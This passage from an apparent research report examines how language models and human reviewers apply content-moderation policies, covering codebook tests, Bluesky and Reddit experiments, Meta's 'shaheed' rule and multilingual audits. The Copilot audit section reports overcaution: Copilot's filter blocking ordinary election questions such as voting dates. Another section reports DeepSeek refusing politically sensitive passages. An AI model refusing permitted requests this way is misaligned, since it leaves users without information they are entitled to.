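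Given the policy, Llama Guard flagged 7.5% of the random posts instead of 11.5%, and a slightly larger share of those flags were right. But it still found only half of the violations, while the general-purpose model found 83%. The exact scores are uncertain because the random posts contained only about 27 violations. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Llama Guard with the full policy found 61% of the violations and the general-purpose model found 96%.

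Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept different policies, found nearly all the violations but also flagged 34% of the random posts, most of them wrongly. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the Mistral model it was built from. Training a model to accept many policies evidently doesn't guarantee that it will apply a new one well.

This comparison is less direct than the codebook tests because nobody altered a definition. Llama Guard may have done badly partly because Meta built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and these differ from social media posts.

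### Whether people would pass

The three codebook studies ran these tests only on models, so they can't show whether people would do better. He and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

A human coder who found "rally" defined as a gathering against something would probably suspect a misprint and ask about it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* tested four models with deliberately wrong definitions in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. "Contradiction", for example, meant that the second sentence had to be true if the first was. GPT-4 responded somewhat like the coder by declining to answer, while the three smaller models labelled the sentences anyway. A test that only scores labels would count the refusal as a failure, though refusing is arguably the most sensible response to a codebook that looks wrong.

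People would also make mistakes. In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment, people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. Coders who had used the old codebook for months might keep applying it, much as the fine-tuned models did. In a fair comparison, both people and models would be told that the swap was deliberate, and the people would include experienced coders as well as newcomers.

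### What a failed test shows

When a model fails one of these tests, something other than the definition influenced its label. The definition's wording can't be the cause, because it stayed the same when the researchers attached it to another name. For the same reason, the tests don't show whether a definition is clear enough to settle a case. The parenting forum's ban on "graphic" descriptions would leave it unclear whether the caesarean post is allowed under any label name, and a model that passed every test would still have to decide what "graphic" means.

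Failing these tests also doesn't mean that a model's ordinary labels are wrong, since names and definitions usually agree. The risk of wrong labels grows when a policy changes, but real changes are smaller than the ones in these tests. No platform would define "rally" as a protest, but it might decide that a rally needs at least ten people. Mishra and colleagues point out that their audit doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary like this. Mamaev and colleagues' experiment, in which newer models changed their labels when the definition changed, comes closer to testing it. Those results are compatible with the audits, since a model might adjust where a category ends but still not apply its name to something entirely different. The newer models might also be better at reading definitions. None of the three codebook studies included a frontier model, and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest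 model in any of them, dates from 2024.

The elephant test comes closest to measuring what a platform needs to know, because platforms often add exceptions to their policies. Before relying on a model, a platform could run its own version of the test by adding an arbitrary exception to the policy and checking that the model applies it to the posts that qualify and to no others.

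## What longer and clearer guidelines achieve

Platforms often respond to a disputed case by adding to the policy. They can describe a rule more fully, list its exceptions, explain the reasons for it or attach worked examples. If the dispute arose because the policy was ambiguous, the added text should reduce disagreement. Researchers have tested this by comparing shorter and longer versions of Reddit's rules, Bluesky's policy and a political science codebook.

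### One set of rules at three lengths

Members of r/AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities, ask each other open-ended questions. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and keep them in three versions. The shortest is a list of rule titles, such as "No questions seeking professional advice". The sidebar version adds a brief description and some examples to each title. The wiki gives the full rules, with exceptions, edge cases and worked examples.

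O'Herlihy and Català had their auditing model check the same 37,286 decisions against each version. As before, a decision counted as ambiguous if the model found that the rules would also support the opposite decision.

| Rules given to the auditor | All decisions judged ambiguous | Removals judged ambiguous | All decisions judged defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% | 32.0% | 97.4% |
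| Titles and descriptions | 8.8% | 10.2% | 98.0% |
| Full rules | 7.4% | 10.2% | 98.1% |

The descriptions eliminated about 3,500 of roughly 6,800 ambiguous verdicts, and the much longer full rules eliminated only about 500 more. The rate of ambiguous verdicts for removals stayed at 10.2%, so the last reduction must have come from approvals.

Descriptions helped removals most, since only a removal needs a rule to support it. If someone asks what to do about a landlord who has kept their deposit, a rule's title alone doesn't make clear whether they are seeking professional advice, but a description that mentions legal questions would. The share of removals that a rule directly and clearly supported rose from 48.5% with the shortest version of the guidelines to 74.6% with the longest.

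These figures show how one model judged the rules. They don't show that reviewers would agree more with one another, or with a model, because nobody asked moderators to decide the posts under each version. Longer rules also give the auditor more sentences to cite, so it may call a removal clearly supported because one of them resembles the post.

Some of the remaining 7.4% is probably model error. If the auditor flagged indefensible decisions as ambiguous as often as it did in Reddit's random sample, about 640 of the roughly 2,760 ambiguous verdicts under the full rules involved indefensible decisions. Excluding such verdicts, the ambiguous share is about 16% under the titles and just under 6% under the full rules.

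Whether an audit uses only the titles of a community's rules or also their descriptions could decide whether a model moderates that community alone. O'Herlihy and Català propose that a model should act alone only where the auditor finds at least 90% of decisions defensible and at most 15% ambiguous. r/AskReddit would fail this test with titles alone and pass with descriptions. Reddit had not adopted the proposal when they wrote. If it did, a community could qualify by publishing longer rules, whether or not its moderators followed them.

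### Labels, reasons and detailed rules

The AskReddit experiment changed how fully one set of rules was written out. Majumdar and colleagues instead varied which parts of Bluesky's policy a model received. They gave every model the label descriptions, either alone or with the rationale, the detailed rules, or both.

On randomly chosen posts, models flagged the most when they had only the label descriptions, far more than the 2.7% that the human annotators considered violations. The detailed rules reduced flagging for every model, roughly halving the rate, and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale reduced flagging for most models, but not for Gemma 3 or Mistral. Adding the rationale to the detailed rules made some models flag slightly more.

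Length alone doesn't explain this, because the rationale is longer than the detailed rules. The difference probably comes from their content. The label description for "rude" covers crude language, so a model might apply it to someone swearing about a late train. The rationale is that users should respect others, which hardly helps with this case. But the detailed rules permit crude language that expresses exasperation at a situation and doesn't attack anyone.

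The detailed rules also raised chance-corrected agreement between most pairs of models, while the rationale left it about the same or slightly lower. This fits the view that general principles leave readers more to interpret than rules about scope do.

On the random posts, gemma4 gave the same safe or unsafe verdict under all four versions for 95% of posts, and qwen3.5 did so for 96%. But nearly all of these posts were harmless under any version. For every 1,000 posts, 40 to 50 verdicts changed, while about 27 posts were violations. A policy change can therefore leave 95% of verdicts the same and still greatly change which posts a platform removes.

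When the models quoted the policy to support their labels on posts Bluesky had moderated, gemma4 never cited 89 of the policy's 177 rules and qwen3.5 never cited 84. These include 71 rules that neither model cited. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, left 65 rules uncited between them.

Bluesky may still need the uncited rules. Its guidelines also cover financial scams, impersonation, copyright and attacks on the site, but the test posts came from nine other categories, such as nudity, threats and rudeness, so even a perfect reader would have had little reason to cite the copyright rule. A model may also use a rule without quoting it. The researchers removed whole parts of the policy, never single rules, so they did not measure what the uncited ones contribute.

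Longer policies also take more time and money to apply. With the full policy, gemma4 processed about 49 posts combining text and an image per minute, compared with 61 with only the label descriptions. The cost of running GPT-5.6 on the benchmark's 4,000 posts rose from $17 to about $63. Gemini's cost rose from $26 to $41, but it was higher, at $48, with the detailed rules and no rationale. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the saving to Gemini reasoning less when it had the whole policy.

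### Examples in place of rules

A platform can also show a model its past decisions. In another condition, the models received the label descriptions, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated for each label, and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the moderated posts at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how closely they resembled the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, the models wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of the harmless random posts, compared with 17.2% for random examples and 28.7% for similar ones. Similar examples produced more than twice as many false "rude" flags as typical ones. The similar examples may have misled the models because a harmless joke about a politician would appear beside ten rude posts about politicians, and the shared subject is easier to notice than the difference in tone.

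The table compares typical examples with the full policy on the random posts. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 in that order.

| Model | Full policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| gemma4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

Gemini did equally well with examples and with the written policy. The other two models found many more violations with examples but also made more false accusations, so their F1 scores changed little. Other open-weight models, such as the Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the written policy. Examples also made gemma4 about six and a half times slower and roughly tripled the cost of the commercial models.

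Examples pass on a platform's mistakes as well as its standards. The annotators judged 16% of the moderated posts in the benchmark to be safe, so some of the posts given to the models as examples of violations probably weren't violations.

### A clearer rule or a higher threshold

A model that flags fewer posts after reading a longer policy may have become better at telling violations from acceptable posts. It may also have simply become more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, treats these as two quantities. Discriminability is how well someone separates two kinds of case, and response bias is how readily they give one of the answers. The standard measure of discriminability is

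d′ = z(share of violations flagged) − z(share of acceptable posts flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the labeller flags violations and acceptable posts equally often.

Suppose a platform lengthens its policy. The model's ability to distinguish violations from other posts (d′) doesn't change, but its threshold for flagging rises.

| | Short policy | Long policy |
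|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80% | 67% |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 6% | 2.5% |
| Total posts flagged | 80 | 42 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| d′ | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The number of flags falls by nearly half and F1 rises by 29%, although the model is no better at recognising violations. F1 improves because acceptable posts are so common that a small cut in the false-flag rate removes many wrong flags. These changes are close to those Majumdar and colleagues report for detailed rules, so a higher threshold for flagging could account for much of the gain. Testing this would require comparing the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable posts flagged for each model at each level of detail.

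F1 can also fail to show a real improvement. Calculated from the published scores, d′ rose from about 2.4 with the full policy to about 3.0 with typical examples for gemma4, and from about 2.0 to 2.7 for GPT-5.6. Both models flagged more readily with examples, but they also seem to have separated the posts better. The evidence is thin because each increase depends on about seven extra violations.

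If a model and a reviewer disagree because the model is too strict, a simple instruction such as "when in doubt, leave it up" may bring their removal rates together, though they could still remove different posts. If they disagree about what counts as an insult, raising the model's threshold for removal will hide some of the disagreements without fixing the cause.

Default instructions can make labels more uniform without making a rule clearer. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as a "no" may raise agreement but reduce validity, so that the labels no longer measure the concept. A political scientist who coded speeches this way would undercount the concept wherever speakers tend to be vague.

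### Revising a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues gave a revised text to both people and models. They used one of the least reliable of their 14 tasks, which asked whether a document from an American foreign policy crisis in the Cold War concerned the adversary's domestic politics or military matters. Many of the documents discuss both. For example, a memo might tie a government's survival to its army's loyalty.

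The three coders and 13 models labelled the same 100 texts under the original codebook and a revised one. Krippendorff's alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also came closer to the coders, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64, about the same as the coders' agreement with one another.

Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse under the revised text, perhaps because it was more complex. A separate test varied the wording of the prompts. Most of the other models changed their answers mainly on texts that divided the coders, but Mistral changed its answers about as often on texts the coders agreed about as on the others, so it seems sensitive to wording even in easy cases. The test doesn't explain Qwen2.5-7B's decline, since that model behaved like the larger ones.

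The cause of the gain is unclear. The researchers attribute it to clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. But the definitions and rules printed in the paper's appendix are almost the same for both versions, and the most obvious addition to the revised one is four sample documents, two military and two political. Either the original version printed there already includes some of the revisions, or the sample documents produced much of the gain.

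The same study also ran a broader test to compare the parts of a codebook. Seven open-weight models labelled texts from all 14 studies using every combination of six prompt components. The table shows how many percentage points each component added, on average, to a model's agreement with the coders.

| Component | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|
| Rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases | 3.1 |
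| Label names with synonyms and related phrases | 1.6 |
| A role, such as an expert coder | 1.3 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 0.6 |
| A definition of the category | 0.6 |
| A summary of the original study and its data | 0.3 |

If the effects add up, all six together add about 7.5 points, and the classification rules account for two fifths of that. The definitions had a small effect, perhaps because the researchers aimed for no more than ten words each. As on Bluesky, statements about which cases fall inside a category helped more than background about its purpose.

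The coders might have agreed more because they had all drifted in the same way from the original study's concept. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by comparing the coders' labels with those of the original study's annotators. Under the revised codebook, the coders disagreed with those annotators about as often as with one another, so the comparison showed no sign of drift.

### Why each addition achieves less

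The simplest reason for diminishing returns is that policy writers settle common disputes first, because those are easiest to notice. Suppose disputes under a forum's rules come in 100 kinds, with the second most common occurring half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If each new clause settles one kind, starting with the most common, the first ten clauses settle 56% of all disputes, the next ten settle 13%, and the last fifty together settle about 13%. r/AskReddit's figures follow a similar pattern, with a drop of 9.4 points from the descriptions and 1.4 from everything after them.

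New text also has to be interpreted. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote another codebook, for a study of whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat. The short version counted speeches that described climate change in terms of security, conflict or instability, and listed existential harm as a borderline case. One ambiguous text came from the Maldives, whose speaker described environmental damage as "threatening the very survival of our people". The longer version partly settles this by counting climate change as a security issue if a speech presents it as an existential threat that requires urgent or emergency measures.

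A coder now has to decide whether the Maldivian speaker conveys urgency. He says climate change is already happening, but the passage contains no call for emergency measures. The revision replaced a broad question about security with a narrower one about urgency, which will be easy to answer for many speeches but difficult for this one. It also changed the concept slightly, since a speech can now qualify without mentioning security or conflict.

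Exceptions can also conflict with each other when they apply to the same post. A policy with four exceptions has six pairs that could conflict, and one with 12 has 66. Most pairs never apply to the same post, but policy writers can't easily tell in advance which ones will. The Bluesky policy given to the models allows crude language about an object or situation and harsh criticism with some substance, but not attacks on people for their religion. If someone writes, "This budget is garbage, and so are the bishops who lobbied for it," the insult to the budget is plainly permitted. Whether the remark about the bishops is substantive criticism, rudeness or intolerance depends on which clause the reader gives priority, and a longer policy gives the reader more clauses to choose from.

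A mechanical rule, such as counting keywords, would lead any two people to the same label, but if "generous" were on the list, they would mark "we thank our generous hosts" as generosity towards the poor. Nakamura and colleagues argue that any codebook that is both usable and faithful to its concept retains some ambiguity, and that new borderline cases keep appearing as the collection of texts grows.

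The researchers also tried to predict which texts readers would disagree about from six general features, including length, rare words, negation, unclear pronouns and typing errors. Only length had a statistically significant effect, and only on disagreement among the human coders. They suspect that ambiguity depends on the combination of a particular passage and a particular rule. If so, general advice about plain writing will help only to a limited extent, and each disputed boundary will need its own decision.

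### Whether the gains carry over to new cases

A revision can settle the cases that prompted it without helping with any others. If the coders of the Cold War documents disagreed about eight memos on military coups, adding a sentence about coups to the guidelines would resolve all eight, but it would raise agreement on those 100 documents far more than on a new sample with only one memo about a coup.

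A weakness of the codebook revision study is that the same three people labelled the same 100 documents twice. By the second round they had already seen the difficult cases, and one of them had written the revision and knew what each new sentence meant. The study does not report how the coders did on documents that played no part in the revision.

Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers from an American online panel to different tasks, with at least ten on each. Some received the original Cold War codebook and others received the revised one, but nobody saw both. The researchers report that the clearer codebook improved the crowd's labels too, so its benefit was not limited to the people who wrote it. The workers labelled 20 of the original 100 documents, so the experiment did not test the codebook on new documents.

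The other two experiments come closer to a test on new cases. r/AskReddit's moderators wrote all three versions of their rules for their own use. The auditor then applied them to a large set of decisions, and nobody rewrote a rule to raise the score. But the rules had developed over ten years of disputes in the same community, so a newer forum that copied their format might gain less.

The models also received a fixed Bluesky policy, which the researchers did not revise after seeing the models' mistakes. The reference labels are a weaker point because the annotators worked from their own codebook, so the improvement in F1 shows that detailed rules brought the models closer to people who were not reading the same text. He and colleagues tested their rewritten rules on new conversations, but with the same model that had guided the rewriting.

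A platform could run a cleaner test at modest cost. It could randomly split a set of disputed posts in half, revise the policy using one half, and give the other half to reviewers who had no part in the revision. Comparing their decisions with a model's under both the old and new versions of the policy would show whether the revision had narrowed the gap. None of these experiments did this with trained reviewers.

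Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising a codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements, then treating the remaining ambiguity as part of the result. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 speeches clearly present climate change as a security threat, 700 clearly do not, and 100 are ambiguous. The researcher would report that between 20% and 30% of the speeches present it as a security threat, depending on how the ambiguous ones are read. If another round of revision settled half of the ambiguous speeches, the range would narrow to five percentage points, and the researcher can judge whether that is worth the work.

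## One global policy applied across languages and cultures

The Cold War codebook and the documents it covered were both in English. A global platform applies its policy to posts in many languages, often through reviewers who read a translation of it. Even if the policy stays fixed, three other things can vary:

- **The language of the post.** A model may understand Greek less well than English, or a Greek word may have no English equivalent.
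- **The language in which someone reads the policy.** A translator has to choose a word for each term in the original, and that word may cover more or less than the original did.
- **The country the reviewer comes from.** A reviewer in Lahore and one in Manchester may read the same English post under the same English policy and know different things about what a phrase signals.

Studies that compare languages often change the posts and the annotators as well. In the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, agreement between annotators varied widely across languages. The annotators were native speakers, so poor command of the language is an unlikely cause. But each language had its own tweets and annotators, and chance-corrected agreement also depends on how common hateful tweets are. The variation therefore doesn't show that the policy was harder to apply in some languages than in others.

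### The rule on "shaheed"

Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" shows what can happen when a platform interprets a word the same way everywhere. The main account is the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an advisory opinion that Meta requested and the Board published in March 2024.

Meta bans support for people and groups that it designates as dangerous. It keeps the list secret, but the list is at least as broad as several public US government lists, which include drug traffickers as well as terrorist organisations. Until the end of 2023, the policy also banned praise of anyone in the most dangerous tier, and Meta always counted calling such a person "shaheed" as praise. Meta normally lets users report on designated people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but it did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed". Each removal brought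 a severe strike, which leads to account restrictions sooner than an ordinary strike.

The public policy never stated this rule directly. Its English version gave a phrase calling a convicted American terrorist a "martyr" as an example of praise, and the Arabic version translated "martyr" in that phrase as "shaheed". The Board accepted that the translation was not necessarily wrong there, but objected to equating the two words everywhere on the basis of a single example. English readers would have learned that calling a terrorist a martyr is praise, which is nearly always true, while Arabic readers would have learned the same about a word with a much wider range of uses.

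"Shaheed" can mean bearing witness, and it is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. People use it for someone who dies while performing a religious duty or serving their country, or in an accident, natural disaster or attack. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Some people also use the word to glorify those who died committing violence.

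In its request to the Board, Meta (2023) acknowledged that news reporters in Pakistan call designated people "shaheed" without sharing their ideology. Meta left up reports that quoted someone else using the word, but removed those that used it in the news organisation's own voice. An English-language outlet could report the same death without an honorific, so the rule restricted journalists more if their conventions called for one.

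Based on the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers, Meta believed that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It had not run a statistical analysis across its policies, but it had better evidence for its policy on dangerous people. Removals for the word were the largest single category under that policy in a sample of reviewed content from November 2021 to January 2022.

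### What a uniform reading removed

The Board gave examples of posts that the ban would remove, including a complaint about a road named after a designated person. It proposed that Meta remove a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack Meta has designated. Posts with these signals could still qualify for the usual exceptions. The table applies the ban and the proposal to the Board's examples and to the kind of Pakistani news report it discussed.

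| Post | Meta's blanket ban | The Board's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A government press release announces a designated person's death and uses the honorific | Remove | Keep |
| A resident complains about a road whose name includes "shaheed" and a designated person's name | Remove | Keep |
| A human rights defender condemns the state's execution of a designated person | Remove | Keep |
| A photo without a clear caption shows placards calling a designated person "shaheed" | Remove | Depends on whether the user's intent is clear enough |
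| A news report on a designated person's death shows him holding a weapon | Remove | Keep if the reviewer recognises it as reporting |
| A relative calls the victim of an attack "shaheed" and condemns the designated attackers by name | Keep, but easily removed by mistake | Keep, but still open to mistakes |

The proposal settles three of the cases that the ban got wrong, but other cases still need judgment. The photo of the placards might break Meta's separate rule against references whose intent is unclear. The relative's post contains the word, names designated people and probably mentions a designated attack, so a hurried reviewer could mistake it for praise of the attackers.

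The Board identified two ways the ban led to excessive removals. Even when reviewers applied it correctly, they removed posts that praised nobody. Reviewers also learned to react to the word, which made them more likely to remove posts about people who were not on the list.

Checks on whether reviewers follow the rules can detect only the second problem. Suppose 1,000 English posts call designated people martyrs and 900 are praise, while 1,000 Arabic posts use "shaheed" and only 400 are praise. A reviewer who removes all 2,000 follows the ban perfectly and agrees with every other reviewer who follows it, but removes 100 harmless English posts and 600 harmless Arabic ones. A model that copied these decisions would have an F1 of 1 in both languages, measured against the reviewers.

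As in the child marriage case, a model that had only the public policy would probably have disagreed with the moderators. In December 2023, Meta replaced the ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references" and deleted the "martyr" example, but it still told moderators to remove posts that called designated people "shaheed". Under the new public text, a model that understood Arabic well would have had little reason to remove the complaint about the road.

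### Why Meta kept the rule, and what changed

Meta began to reconsider its approach in 2020 and consulted 44 outside experts and organisations, but it reached no consensus. It mainly worried about whether reviewers and software could apply a more nuanced rule to so many posts. It also argued that even if people could read every post containing the word, they often could not tell what the writer intended.

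Meta offered the Board two alternatives to the ban. Under the first, a reviewer would have to establish that a post was, for example, news or academic debate before checking it for praise and signals of violence. Under the second, the reviewer would check only for praise, other violations and signals of violence. Meta expected the first to need more training and human review and to produce more errors. The Board chose a version of the second, with three signals instead of Meta's six, but added exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. It accepted that this made the rule harder to apply.

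Some Board members who disagreed with the majority pointed out that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify violence, which can help them recruit. Others argued that Meta should err towards safety because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. Still others preferred the option that started with the exceptions. Meta had found no concrete evidence that online use of the word leads to violence, although courts in a few cases had treated its use as part of the evidence for a terrorist offence.

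After the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023, the Board delayed its opinion and commissioned further research. Of more than 12,000 public posts containing "shaheed", only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a designated person or group. This is good evidence of how people ordinarily use the word, but weaker evidence about posts covered by the ban. The researchers could not see posts Meta had already removed, and most of the posts they did see never fell under the ban.

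According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the company promised in May 2024 to study the proposed rule. Its policy and enforcement teams then tested draft guidance on real posts from the markets where the word is common. In July, Meta agreed to adopt the rule in full because the Board's three signals seemed to catch the most harmful posts without restricting too much speech.

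Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) confirms that the company changed the policy. The Board's data team then found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. This suggests the change had an effect, but the count includes posts about people who were never on Meta's list, and news events could also have made the word more common. The figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts were harmless, so it cannot settle the disagreement between the Board's majority and minority.

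SMEX, a digital rights group, called Meta's initial response vague and criticised the company for still refusing to publish its list. Others thought the Board had gone too far. CyberWell's *Shaheed*, for example, criticises the Board for loosening the rule, and the group had said during the Board's consultation that it feared more terrorist propaganda and recruitment.

### Human enforcement in different languages

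Meta's treatment of "shaheed" was one of several complaints about its enforcement in Arabic. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to examine its conduct in Israel and Palestine during May 2021. Meta (2025) says it chose a rapid review over a full human rights assessment so that work could start quickly. NDTV reports that a study commissioned by Meta, evidently this one, found an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians and other Arabic-speaking users. Meta (2023) stated that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings or methods.

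The Board also overturned Meta's removal of a post in which an Urdu-language newspaper reported a Taliban announcement about plans to let women and girls return to education. Meta had treated the post as praise of a designated group. The error could have come from a poor understanding of Urdu, an unclear definition of praise or a reviewer who was too cautious about anything involving the Taliban. Individual cases like this show that errors happen, but not whether they are more common in Urdu than in English.

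Platforms can also remove too little content in languages they neglect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, by Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), cites research that traced Facebook's failure to remove posts inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar partly to a lack of staff and resources for languages with fewer users.

Error rates for each language would show how common these problems are. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish assessments of its automated systems that outsiders could compare across languages or regions, and to explain how it checks its reviewers' accuracy. Meta described its audits but declined to publish results by language or region. According to the Board's statements, Meta agreed to implement five of its seven recommendations in full and two, including this one, in part. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Meta's reviewers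 apply the same policy equally well in Arabic, Hebrew and English.

### One chatbot in ten languages

Researchers can test models from outside more easily, because they can enter the same request in several languages. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) did this with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. After Dutch broadcasters showed that Copilot would help create election propaganda, Microsoft promised safeguards. By mid-2024, separate software was replacing many of the model's answers about elections with a notice that the chatbot could not respond.

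The researchers wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament elections and half about the US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine more languages, had native speakers check the translations and entered every question twice. On the European questions, Copilot blocked 93% of its answers in English and 23% in Greek. On the American questions, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German.

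Copilot blocked fewer answers in German than in Polish, although German has more speakers, so the number of speakers does not explain the pattern. The wording of the question also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the terms that tied a question to one election. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 39% of the questions with European terms and 74% of those with American ones. Microsoft may have built the software mainly around English and American terms, but it has not explained how the software works.

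The audit measured how unevenly Copilot blocked election questions across languages. It could not show whether Copilot applied a written policy differently in each language, because Microsoft gave the researchers no text stating which questions Copilot should refuse, so no question had a reference label. Stanusch and colleagues regard strict blocking as safer because chatbots make mistakes about elections. But strict blocking can also keep a voter from learning the date of an election. Copilot may therefore have blocked too many questions in English as well as too few in Greek.

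When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, Copilot's blocking rate for the European questions had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. It was about 30% in all four languages they checked. Copilot had become more consistent across languages only because it blocked less, so equal rates alone do not show that a system applies a policy correctly.

Dai and colleagues collected Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics, translated them into Chinese and asked models to repeat them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model that they tested in both languages, refused passages about topics sensitive in China at high rates, while OpenAI's models did not. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". A developer's country and its laws may therefore influence a model's decisions somewhat as a reviewer's country influences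 the reviewer's.

The same audit found that refusals change without notice. GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel in August 2025. A platform that tested a model's treatment of different languages in July could get different results in September, even if its own policy had stayed the same.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment could separate the effects of language and culture by varying one at a time. Bilingual reviewers in one country could label the same Arabic posts, with half the reviewers reading the policy in English and half in Arabic. Any consistent difference between the groups would come from the translation. Reviewers in Egypt and Lebanon could then label those posts using the Arabic policy, which would show the effect of the country. A model could replace the bilingual reviewers, because it can read the policy in either language without remembering its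 earlier answers.

The effect of a post's language is harder to isolate because translating a post may also change its meaning. Suppose a Lebanese user writes that a cousin became a "shaheed" when his house collapsed. The translation "martyr" would wrongly suggest in English that he died for a cause, while "he died" would lose the respect in the original. A model that treats the original and the translation differently might be reading both correctly.

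Researchers need native speakers to confirm that an original text and its translation would have the same effect on their readers. If no such translation exists, they can compare posts originally written in each language, but then they must check that the posts are equally hard to judge. The Copilot audit largely avoided this problem because questions about when and how to vote translate fairly well.

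### Why decisions differ between languages

A policy could work worse in some languages because of poor command of the language, too few past decisions in it, or words that have different effects from their nearest equivalents in other languages.

Poor command of a language is the easiest of these causes to understand. A model trained on little Quechua text may miss an insult in Quechua, and a reviewer who speaks one dialect of Arabic may misread a post in another. Better models and more reviewers would help. But poor command of a language explains little of the "shaheed" case, since a reviewer with perfect Arabic would still have removed the road complaint under Meta's instructions. It is also a poor explanation for Copilot's low blocking rate in German, because language models have plenty of German text to learn from.

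A lack of past decisions affects the rules as well as the people and software that apply them. A company that hears mostly about English cases will write exceptions that mostly fit English. Classifiers also have fewer labelled posts to learn from in languages with fewer users.

More past decisions in a language help only if they follow a rule that suits that language. Meta had plenty of past decisions on "shaheed", but the rule behind them was too broad. Years of removals would have trained its automated systems to treat the word beside a designated person's name as a violation, and many of the labels from those removals became wrong when the rule changed.

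Differences in how people use words best explain the "shaheed" case. Reclaimed slurs cause similar problems in English. Better language skills won't solve these problems if the policy gives a word only one meaning. The company has to change the policy or give reviewers guidance on how people use the word.

Native speakers can help separate these causes. If a reviewer and a model both know the rule but disagree, and fluent speakers side with the reviewer, the model may lack language skills or examples. If fluent speakers agree that both followed the rule but think the decision defeats the rule's purpose, the rule probably doesn't fit the language.

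### The case for local rules and the case for a global one

The case for local rules is that the same written rule can burden people very differently. Meta's rule on "shaheed" looked uniform, but it restricted speakers of Arabic, and of other languages that have borrowed the word, much more than English speakers. A policy against glorifying violence has to identify the words that do so in each language, which may not be translations of one another. The Board warned against automatically applying its conclusions about "shaheed" to "martyr", because the English word varies less in meaning.

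Supporters of a global rule can answer that local rules may give governments more control over speech. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that were blocked in particular countries. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort them by the apparent reason for blocking. The largest category was harmful content, such as racism and obscenity, in Germany and France, and politics in India and Turkey. One tweet blocked in India accused the country of using cluster bombs against civilians in Kashmir.

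These figures depend on a model's guesses about the reasons for the restrictions, and on tweets that were still available when the researchers collected them. They also concern restrictions in individual countries, where the rules differed, so they don't show how reviewers in those countries would read one policy. But they do show what can happen when local standards are defined by what the local authorities want to suppress.

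Platforms restrict some content country by country alongside their global policies. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), restrictions based on local law on Facebook and Instagram fell from over 35 million in the first half of 2025 to over 27 million in the second. Meta attributes the fall mainly to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia.

A global rule is also easier to apply when people and words cross borders. "Shaheed" is used in Arabic, Urdu and other languages, and an Arabic speaker in Berlin may write for relatives in Beirut. If the rule varied by country, the platform would have to choose between the writer's country and the readers'. A single rule avoids that choice, is easier to teach to reviewers, and lets users in different countries know the same standard covers them all.

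The two positions are closer than they seem, because a platform can keep one definition of what it bans and write separate guidance on how people express it in each language. The Board's proposal works roughly this way. Glorifying terrorist violence stays forbidden everywhere, but Meta has to assess which words count as glorification in each language. This protects users from local authorities better than separate policies for each country would, because the guidance can explain what a word means without changing what the platform forbids.

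This kind of guidance costs money and can go wrong. Someone has to write it, update it as usage changes, and check that reviewers and models follow it. Even signals that seem universal can need a local explanation. A picture of a weapon might suggest approval in one post, but Pakistani news organisations commonly show men with weapons when reporting those men's deaths.

Platforms would also have to publish the guidance. Under the blanket ban, an Arabic-speaking journalist could have followed Meta's public policy carefully and still had a post removed.

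## What stress tests of model specifications found

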